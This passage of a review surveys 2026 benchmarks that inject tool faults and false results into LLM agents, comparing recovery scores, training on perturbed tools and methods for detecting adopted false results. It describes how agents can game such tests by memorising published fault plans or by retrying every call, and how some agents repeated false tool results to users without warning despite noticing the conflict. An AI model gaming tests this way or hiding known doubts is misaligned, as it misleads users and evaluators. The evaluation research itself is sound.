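The timeout in Dana's shop would look like this:

```
Trigger:   the first call to cancel_order
Fault:     return "request timed out, nothing changed, try again"
Recovery:  later calls work normally
```

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) classifies each type of fault by whether a retry can succeed. A retry can fix a brief timeout or a temporary rate limit, but not a suspended account or schema drift. After schema drift, the agent has to rewrite the call. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) also vary whether a fault is permanent, transient or intermittent.

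The recovery rule largely determines what the test measures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the fault occurs once and later calls work, so an agent can often recover by retrying. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses an environment with real files, databases and shell commands, and each task has a planned alternative route, so it can test whether an agent finds another way to do the work.

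A planned fault may also never happen. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, timeouts occurred in 99% of the runs where they were planned, but schema drift occurred in only 74%, because it affects one tool and occurs only if the agent calls that tool. The researchers reasonably excluded the runs without a fault, but agents that take different routes may then be compared on different tasks.

### Three baselines with the same score

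*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) contains 6,800 tasks with simulated records, searches, files and calendars. Each task has its own fault plan, which can include timeouts, rate limits, permission errors, schema drift or misleadingly reworded error messages. A fixed seed makes every run repeatable.

Each task limits the agent's steps, calls and retries. To prevent endless retrying from hiding a weakness, the benchmark also reports success within a budget of *k* tool calls:

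S(k) = (tasks solved with at most *k* calls) / (all tasks).

Sigdel and Baral ran three baselines, all hand-written programs rather than language models, on the 1,000 public test tasks. The first follows a fixed strategy, the second also repairs common errors in arguments, and the third adds a simple check of the rules.

| | Fixed strategy | With repair | With repair and rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
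| Success, all tasks | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Success, timeout tasks | 49.9% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Recovery, timeout tasks | 0% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Success, schema drift tasks | 50.3% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Recovery, schema drift tasks | 0% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Success, permission and rate limit tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two programs with repair recovered from about half the timeouts and the fixed strategy recovered from none, yet all three solved practically the same share of timeout tasks. Sigdel and Baral don't explain how the fixed strategy solved half of these tasks without recovering. Perhaps those tasks didn't need the call that failed, or the fault never occurred. To find out whether recovering helped, researchers have to compare how many tasks the agents solved, because a recovery rate only describes what happened after an error.

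S(k) was 25% at every limit from 4 to 32 calls, so every successful run needed at most four calls, and a higher limit would not have helped these programs. Their complete failure on permission errors and rate limits may mean that the programs are too simple, or that some of the tasks are impossible within their limits. Running a reference solution on each task would settle this.

Language models can also earn a high recovery score from a fixed habit. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the run with one response changed. An agent using Llama, the weakest of five, passed 3 of 10 timeout tests. It passed all 10 when a small program around the unchanged model repeated failed calls automatically.

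The best fixed recovery policy depends on the faults in the test. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) compares such policies on replayed failures. Always retrying completed 26.8% of the cases, while always choosing a replacement completed 89.3% at twice the cost per case, and neither policy involves working out what went wrong.

### Memorising the fault plan

Sigdel and Baral publish every fault trigger with its task. This lets other researchers check the results, but a model trained on the published tasks could learn in advance which calls will fail. If the plan for Dana's task specifies a permission error for `list_orders`, the model can learn to avoid that tool.

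A model can also learn patterns that many plans share. *AgentRobustBench* has six runtime errors, each with one published message. The error always occurs on the agent's first call, and the checker then compares the agent's next call with the same correct answer. An agent that ignored the message and repeated its first call would score about as well as it does when nothing fails, so it would appear almost perfectly robust.

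Designers have several alternatives to a public, fixed plan:

| Fault plan | What a model can still memorise | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | Each task's faults and the patterns they share | None, since every agent gets the same plan |
| Fresh seeds for each round of testing | Shared patterns | Older models have to be run again |
| Private | Whatever leaks out through test runs | Outsiders cannot check the plan or repeat the test |
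| Drawn separately for each run | Shared patterns | Agents face different faults, so luck matters more |

To see how much luck matters, suppose each task has a 50% chance of a fault, and two equally good agents pass 90% of tasks without a fault and 30% with one. Each agent attempts 200 tasks. If the engine draws faults separately for each agent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.48 / 200), or 4.9 points. If both agents get the same faults, it is √(0.30 / 200), or 3.9 points. With separate faults, the researcher would need 320 tasks for the same precision.

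Sharing seeds between agents avoids this drawback. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes faults that vary by task, trial, step and attempt, with the same seeds for every method compared. However, the paper also lists the method among the inputs to each seed. If that is literally true, different methods would get different faults, which the shared seeds are meant to prevent.

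A designer could choose a seed only after developers have submitted their agents, use it for every agent, and then publish it. Nobody could memorise the plan in advance, and outsiders could still check it. Toh and colleagues, whose simulated computer produces random failures during a run, also reduce the role of luck by not counting failed actions against the agent's budget.

None of these measures removes a pattern built into the fault engine, such as a second call that always works. The designer also has to vary the recovery rule, so that sometimes a retry works, sometimes the agent has to change its call, and sometimes it should stop and report the problem.

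### Where a tool call goes wrong

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, compared visible failures with other disruptions to a single tool call. They tested seven models with 16 simulated tools, which produced 15,456 results:

| What changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Errors and other problems while the tool ran | 68.8% |
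| The result the tool returned | 45.5% |

In the tests with runtime problems, the models had to state whether the call had succeeded, what kind of failure had occurred, whether to retry, and what the final result was. They were right about retrying 94.9% of the time and about the type of failure 91.7% of the time, but gave the correct final result only 73.8% of the time. They could usually recognise a visible failure when asked, but the tests don't show whether they would act on that knowledge during a longer task.

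Altering the returned result lowered success the most for every model, but some of those tasks may have been impossible. Models succeeded on only 14.2% of tasks of the hardest type, which removed evidence from the result. A person who reviewed a sample could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 lightly altered cases but only 7 of the 20 heavily altered ones. Without the tasks that removed evidence, average success on altered results would be about 56%, still the lowest in the table.

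Most fault engines inject one fault at a time, which may understate the difficulty of real work. When Zheng and colleagues combined two moderate disruptions, the average success rate was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% under the harder disruption alone.

### When retrying is the wrong answer

*AgentRobustBench* applies 22 perturbations to 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks and tests 21 models, mostly small open ones. Rewording the request or the tool descriptions lowered scores by less than 5 points. Adding a duplicate or similar tool usually lowered them by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by about 40.

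The largest of these drops overstates the problem, because an agent that fails the test may be behaving sensibly. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent correctly chooses `country_info.capital`. The perturbation adds a tool called `cou_info.cap` and counts only that tool as correct, although the original tool is still available and the question hasn't changed.

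The runtime errors raise a similar problem. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.9% without errors and between 52% and 67% after a timeout, a server error or either of two faulty responses. It scored 7.0% after a rate limit and 9.5% after a refused permission. These two errors account for most of its average drop of 28 points.

The permission message is for invalid or expired credentials. Repeating the call would not normally help, so a sensible agent might stop and tell the user. *AgentRobustBench* gives that agent zero because it credits only a correct second call. The equivalent test by Mazumder and Lia passes an agent that reports the refusal and doesn't try to work around it. The same behaviour can therefore pass one benchmark and fail the other, so a score is hard to interpret unless the designer has decided what a good agent should do after each error.

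A model can also retry after one failure but not persist sensibly when the failure recurs. One small model recovered from 47.7% of single timeouts, but from only 14.6% of timeouts that could recur up to three times.

Larger models were not reliably better at handling errors. Runtime errors lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 29 points and Qwen3-32B's by 38. In 1,350 runs, Iannillo and Owotogbe found that a 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its normal score than a 20-billion-parameter model. Average task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Many of the injected faults were permanent, so even an ideal agent might have lost points.

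### Training on altered tools

The designers of *AgentRobustBench* also tested whether training on varied tools makes an agent more robust. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards for choosing the right tool and arguments, and compared four versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

1. The base model had no additional training on tools.
2. The clean version, which another team had released, had trained on about 4,000 ordinary examples.
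3. The altered version trained on 3,905 examples, each with one perturbation.
4. The mixed version trained on about half ordinary and half altered examples.

The researchers spread the altered examples evenly over 16 of the 22 perturbations: four ways of rewording the text, six kinds of duplicate or similar tool, and six kinds of misleading information about cost or speed. They left out all six runtime errors to see whether any improvement would carry over to them.

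Without perturbations, the clean and altered versions scored about the same, at 63.8% and 64.3%. Training on altered tools reduced the drop caused by misleading information from 45.0 points to 33.1. The drop from duplicate or similar tools stayed at about 14 points, even though the training included such tools. Rewording had lowered the clean version's score by only 2 points, so there was little to improve.

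The drop from runtime errors shrank from 31.5 points to 23.1, although the model had never seen one in this training. The mixed version improved by a similar amount. The researchers describe this as closing about 27% of the gap, but the results for the base model put it in perspective:

| Error on the first call | Base model | Clean version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
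| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unreadable response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Response in an unexpected format | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Refused permission | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Average of the six errors | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Training on ordinary examples made the clean version worse than the base model at handling errors. The altered version scores 9 points higher than the clean version but only about 4 points higher than the base model, so more than half of its advantage over the clean version comes from avoiding that loss. On timeouts, rate limits and refused permissions, the altered version does about as well as the base model.

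A fifth version learned by imitating ordinary examples instead of by reinforcement learning. It scored 59.8% without errors and 2.1% on average after an error. This drop is what one would expect if the model had learned that tools always work, but training may instead have left it unable to produce a valid call after an unfamiliar message.

The researchers attribute the improvement on runtime errors to greater persistence. In 1,194 tests with errors, the clean version stopped without making a second tool call 380 times and the altered version about 240 times. Wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462. Persistence is always the right choice in this benchmark, because the correct second call is the same whatever the error. The model also improved on errors that were absent from training, but that doesn't show it had learned to read them.

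A separate comparison shows more clearly how far the training carries over. The researchers trained one model on rewording and on duplicate or similar tools, then tested it on misleading information. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for the clean version. Including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3%. Roughly a third of the total gain therefore came from training on other perturbations, and the rest required training on misleading information.

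In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained models to diagnose a failed call before correcting it. Their own test set breaks calls in the same four ways as the training set, so a high score could reflect familiarity with those errors rather than an ability to diagnose new ones. Their results on BFCL v3, an independent test of tool use, are more informative. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on conversations with several turns rose modestly, from 11.0% to 14.9%.

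### When the reliable tool changes

In a long session, an agent may form a habit that later stops working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. The agent arranges meetings using three groups of tools that do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The others return only a failure message, and the tools' names and descriptions don't indicate which group works.

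The first group works until turn 15, when the second takes over. After turn 40, the harness splits the session into three copies. In one, the second group keeps working, which provides a control. In another, the first group works again, and in the last, the third group works for the first time. Ye ran 16 sessions per model and measured the share of turns in which the agent completed the task after the split:

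| Group that works after turn 40 | MiMo V2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (no change) | 100% | 94% | 80% | 98% |
| First (worked earlier) | 99% | 75% | 74% | 100% |
| Third (never worked before) | 60% | 66% | 39% | 87% |

All four models did worst when they had to switch to a group that had never worked before. The control rules out session length as an explanation, because the copies are identical up to the split.

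GPT-5.5 often called several groups on the same turn, so its high completion rate doesn't mean that it identified the working group. An agent that called all three every time would always reach the one that works, without reading any results. Ye therefore also calculates the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplies these shares together. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14 out of 1 on this measure.

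An instruction to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure raised GPT-5.5's average to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. It barely helped MiMo or Gemini. Because the instruction states the strategy, the improvement shows that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek can follow it but not that they would have found it themselves.

The habits in this test form during the session, so they are not evidence that a model memorised tool behaviour in training. Memorisation could still become a problem, because although Ye shuffles the order in which the tools appear, the changes always come after the same turns. A model trained on the published schedule could learn when to switch without noticing that anything had failed.

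## Experiments in which tools return false results

An agent can handle many errors with a fixed reaction, such as retrying, because the error message shows that something has gone wrong. A false result gives no such signal. Suppose `cancel_order` returns "order 1187 cancelled, refund issued" but leaves the order unchanged. The agent can discover this only by checking the message against other evidence, for example by calling `list_orders` again.

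Some benchmarks return false tool results by design or by accident, and researchers also use fault engines to insert them. Such tests are realistic, because real tools also return false results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with plausible but mistaken requests. Eleven returned at least one wrong result without an error. Ten of them ignored a misnamed search filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large.

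### A tool that contradicts memory

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use a tool's result when it differs from what they probably remember. It has 1,000 single-question tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns an unexpected value, such as a share price of $247.83 when the training data would suggest about $180. The other 250 are controls, which the model should answer from general knowledge even though the tools are available.

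The model first decides whether to call a tool. It then has to write its answer without making any more calls. A rule-based program and two language models label each run, and the majority decides. Two Llama 3.1 models behaved very differently from the other 17:

| Label | Meaning | 17 models | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Called the tool and used its result | 65.3–86.3% | 62.6% | 47.3% |
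| Tool skipped | Made no valid call | 11.8–28.5% | 24.2% | 20.6% |
| Result ignored | Called the tool but didn't use its result | 0.7–5.5% | 11.2% | 30.4% |
| Output fabricated | Added invented details to the result | 0.1–2.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Unnecessary call (controls only) | Called a tool when none was needed | 0–1.6% | 77.7% | 98.4% |

In most failures among the 17 models, the model skipped the tool call. It never saw the surprising value, so these runs don't show how it would have treated that value. When the models did call the tool, Grok-4.3, the highest scorer, ignored the result about 2% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B ignored it about 38% of the time.

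Llama 3.1 70B called a tool for most of the control questions, while Qwen2.5-7B never did. The 750 tool tasks alone would not have revealed this difference, because Llama scored only about 3 points below Qwen on them.

A low rate of ignored tool results doesn't show that a model weighed the evidence. The system prompt for the finance tasks describes the tool's result as "ground truth" and requires the model to report it even if it contradicts what the model remembers. The model is allowed to express doubts only after reporting the value. An agent that copied every result without evaluating it would therefore perform perfectly on the finance tool tasks. Soni also didn't test what each model remembered, so a wrong number in an answer may not have come from memory.

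### Announced and silent failures

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tests models with tools that sometimes return wrong results, so a model that copies every result would do badly. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks. Three of the four faults (a timeout, a missing tool and schema drift) produce an error message. The fourth, silent corruption, leaves the stored data correct but changes what the tool returns: a number moves by 20% to 60%, a list loses an item, or a field gets a different value. The analysis covers 1,694 of the 1,920 runs, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred.

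Detection was measured with a language model that read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, then labelled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there had been a fault. On 92 runs that a person also labelled, the two sets of labels matched 86% of the time.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
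|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents detected 91.3% of the announced faults and 58.8% of the silent ones. But they also reported problems in 26.8% of the fault-free runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the detections are probably false alarms. If false alarms are equally common in runs with faults, agents reacted to the silent fault itself in only 44% of cases, or (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8). The same correction lowers the figure for announced faults only slightly, to 88%.

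The last column also needs a baseline, because models vary so much that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery below that rate. The figure for silent corruption is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only the state of the environment. An agent that reads a false refund amount and repeats it to Dana still leaves the database correct.

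When two of the models were instructed to check after every call whether the result was as expected, detection of silent corruption went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Reasoning models noticed faults at a rate 9.3 points lower than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they changed their next action more often.

Faults are harder to compare when agents meet them at different points in their runs, so *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same recorded history of an e-commerce task, up to the same point. The models then received either the right value, a plausible wrong one or a visible failure. They completed 72–83% of the 167 tasks with the right value, 51–56% after a visible failure and 28–40% after a wrong value. They noticed the wrong value in only 21–34% of runs. Among agents that noticed a problem, those that called the original tool again succeeded 65.5% of the time,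 compared with 38.7% for those that didn't.

### When to trust the tool

ToolFailBench rewards a model for trusting the tool over its memory, while tests that silently corrupt the tool's results reward it for doubting the tool. A model trained on only one of these tests could learn a habit that makes it fail the other.

Share prices change every day and a model's memory may be years old, so an agent in ToolFailBench should report the price the tool returns, give its date, and mention it if the price looks odd. When a result conflicts with something established earlier in the run, such as a list that is missing an item it had before, the agent should check it with another call before acting. If it can't check, it should tell the user that the value is in doubt.

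Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, designed a test that neither habit can pass. They asked each model 542 factual questions without a tool, then asked them again with a right or wrong tool result. This established whether the model's own answer and the tool's result were correct before they scored its response. The table gives results for four small instruction-tuned models:

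| Model's own answer | Tool's result | Right response | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keep the answer | Kept it in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool | Followed it in 86.0–93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Report the conflict and give no answer | Repeated the tool's wrong result in 78.4–86.0% |

In the fourth case, both are right and the model only has to repeat the answer.

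The result in the first row is less damning than it looks, because the models had only one answer from memory, one from the tool and no way to call the tool again. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on 24% of questions, and the tool will be right in 19 of those 24 cases. Always following this tool is sensible, even though an agent that does so will fail every test question where the tool is wrong.

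Training a model to resist false tool results can also make it follow correct ones less often. After Varlamov and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of both right and wrong tool results, it kept its own correct answers 41.8 points more often, but followed correct tools 27.6 points less often. Two of the other models trained with the same method also kept their correct answers more often, with no detectable drop in how often they followed correct tools.

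An agent that notices a conflict and doesn't tell the user is harder to defend. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from web searches, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. In the code runs where two Qwen models gave the false answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and included the correct value 64–73% of the time. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning to the user.

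Six models adopted 40.2% of the false results that came from running code, but only 1.8% of the same numbers when the user supplied them. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to the tool, but the gap suggests that the models often did not check calculations they could have checked.

### Did the agent see the evidence?

Experiments in which tools return false results often report an adoption rate, the share of runs in which the agent treated the false result as true in a message or an action. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that an agent may have seen no evidence against the false result when it relied on it, so readers can easily mistake the adoption rate for the rate at which agents disregard evidence.

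To separate these cases, He and colleagues record two moments in each transcript. T_E is the step at which the agent has seen enough to refute the false result. T_S is the step at which it first uses the affected fact, correctly or not. There are three possible conditions:

- **Before** (T_E < T_S): the evidence appeared before the agent used the fact.
- **Late** (T_S < T_E): the evidence appeared only afterwards.
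- **Absent** (T_E = ∞): the evidence never appeared in the run.

The evidence against a false result must come from a source at least as authoritative as the result, concern the same record and request, and be unaffected by the fault. The agent must also be able to see everything needed to establish the contradiction.

In the airline case, a customer asks to change a flight. The update tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The same false claim to the customer can then come about in three ways:

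| | Before | Late | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The tool reports success | The tool reports success | The tool reports success |
| Next | The agent rereads the reservation, which shows the old flight | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed |
| Then | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent rereads the reservation, which shows the old flight | The conversation ends |

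All three count as adoption, but only in the first did the agent make the claim despite having seen the evidence.

The full experiment by He et al. had 1,191 runs with five models and four kinds of fault, set in the airline and retail tests of τ-bench. It used only cases where an agent could have found the evidence in time through its ordinary tools. The main analysis of the false airline update covers 141 runs, one for each model on each case it had solved without a fault. Agents adopted the false report in 101 of these runs. The evidence appeared in time in 17 of the 101, appeared too late in 27, and never appeared in the other 57.

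He and colleagues also give the timing for each model, so it is possible to work out how many runs of each kind there were in total:

| Evidence | Runs | Adopted the false report | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 57 | 17 | 30% |
| Late | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| Absent | 57 | 57 | 100% |
| All | 141 | 101 | 72% |

The raw rate of 72% is a fair measure of how often the false report affected what agents said or did in this test. It overstates how often agents disregarded evidence, which they did in 30% of the runs where they had it in time. The difference between 30% and 100% may not be due to the evidence alone, because agents chose whether to look, and an agent that looks may be more careful in other ways.

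The raw rate also doesn't show why models differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the false report in all 30 of its runs without ever seeing the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the report once. Because DeepSeek didn't check, its result doesn't show what it would have done if it had.

An agent that doesn't check the result has failed if the task calls for checking. But according to the tool's description, a success message means the change has gone through, and a human clerk would often rely on that too. Whether an agent should reread every record depends on how often the tool fails and how much harm a mistake would do. Scoring agents only by how often they accept false results assumes that they should reread every record.

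The test's design can also determine whether agents look for evidence. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. The number of runs in which the agent had evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which it adopted the false result rose from 76 to all 115. A test designer could therefore greatly change a model's adoption rate without changing the model.

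A different fault provides the clearest evidence that agents overlook contradictions. It moved the return flight to a date before the outbound one. The same tool result contained both dates, so agents could have noticed the contradiction without looking anything up, but they adopted the false date in all 149 runs.

A checker that reads only the last message would get the airline runs backwards. By the end, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late no longer stood by the false report, while 14 of the 17 that saw it in time and adopted the report anyway still stood by it.

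### Finding these events automatically

He and colleagues also tested whether automated methods could find these events, using 120 runs that human reviewers had labelled and 40 runs without faults. A language model that received only the transcript, the tool descriptions and the airline's or shop's rules found 56% of the adoptions. When it also received a description of the fault and of the evidence against it, it found 83%, and 81% of its positive verdicts were correct. But its accuracy in identifying the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false result was only 49%. This is a serious weakness because an error of one step can change the classification from "before" to "late".

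The model also confused receiving a false result with relying on it. It gave a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent had received a false result but not relied on it, and wrongly labelled 16 of them as adoptions. AgentRx, an existing system for diagnosing failed runs, found 93% of adoptions when evidence against the false result came in time and 90% when it came late, but only 9% when it never appeared, because a false success looks like a real one if nothing in the transcript contradicts it.

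Rules written for each fault worked much better. The program that He and colleagues wrote matched the reviewers' judgements on adoption in 111 of 120 runs and on timing in 66 of the 70 runs where timing applied. Such rules, like fixed rules for detecting cheating, work only when the designer knows in advance what to look for.

### False results that a habit can beat

An agent can also get past a false result through a fixed habit. In *RITE*, calling the original tool again returns the right value whenever the recorded tasks cover that call. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, each fault occurs only once. An agent trained on either test could learn to make every call twice and use the second result, without comparing the two.

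In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested this weakness by falsifying what a tool reported about a small data table while leaving the table itself intact. When only the first result was false, running the task a second time helped, even without an instruction to check anything. When later results could be false too, some agents checked and still gave the false answer. Tests therefore need both kinds of fault, as well as runs in which a surprising result is true, so that agents can't do well just by repeating every call.

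To detect a fault that affects every call, the agent needs to send a different query rather than repeat the same one. Dip and colleagues use a rule that any correct counting tool must satisfy. Suppose Dana's shop has 400 lamp orders, 60 of them unshipped. The agent can't detect the fault from any single count, so it requests the total, the shipped count and the unshipped count, and checks that the last two add up to the total. If the tool ignores the shipping filter, it returns 400 each time, and the shipped and unshipped counts add up to 800 instead of 400.

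Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with faults of this kind. When the harness ran the check and warned the agent that the count had failed, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. When the agent received the warning and was also allowed to answer that the count "cannot be determined", the figure fell to 18.2%. A general instruction to be cautious, without the check, had almost no effect.

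Much of the apparent disregard for evidence in this test therefore came from agents that assumed they had to give a number. A benchmark that plants false results, like one with impossible tasks, should let agents decline to answer and credit them when they have good reason. It should score declining separately from finding the right answer, because an agent that always declined would never be wrong.
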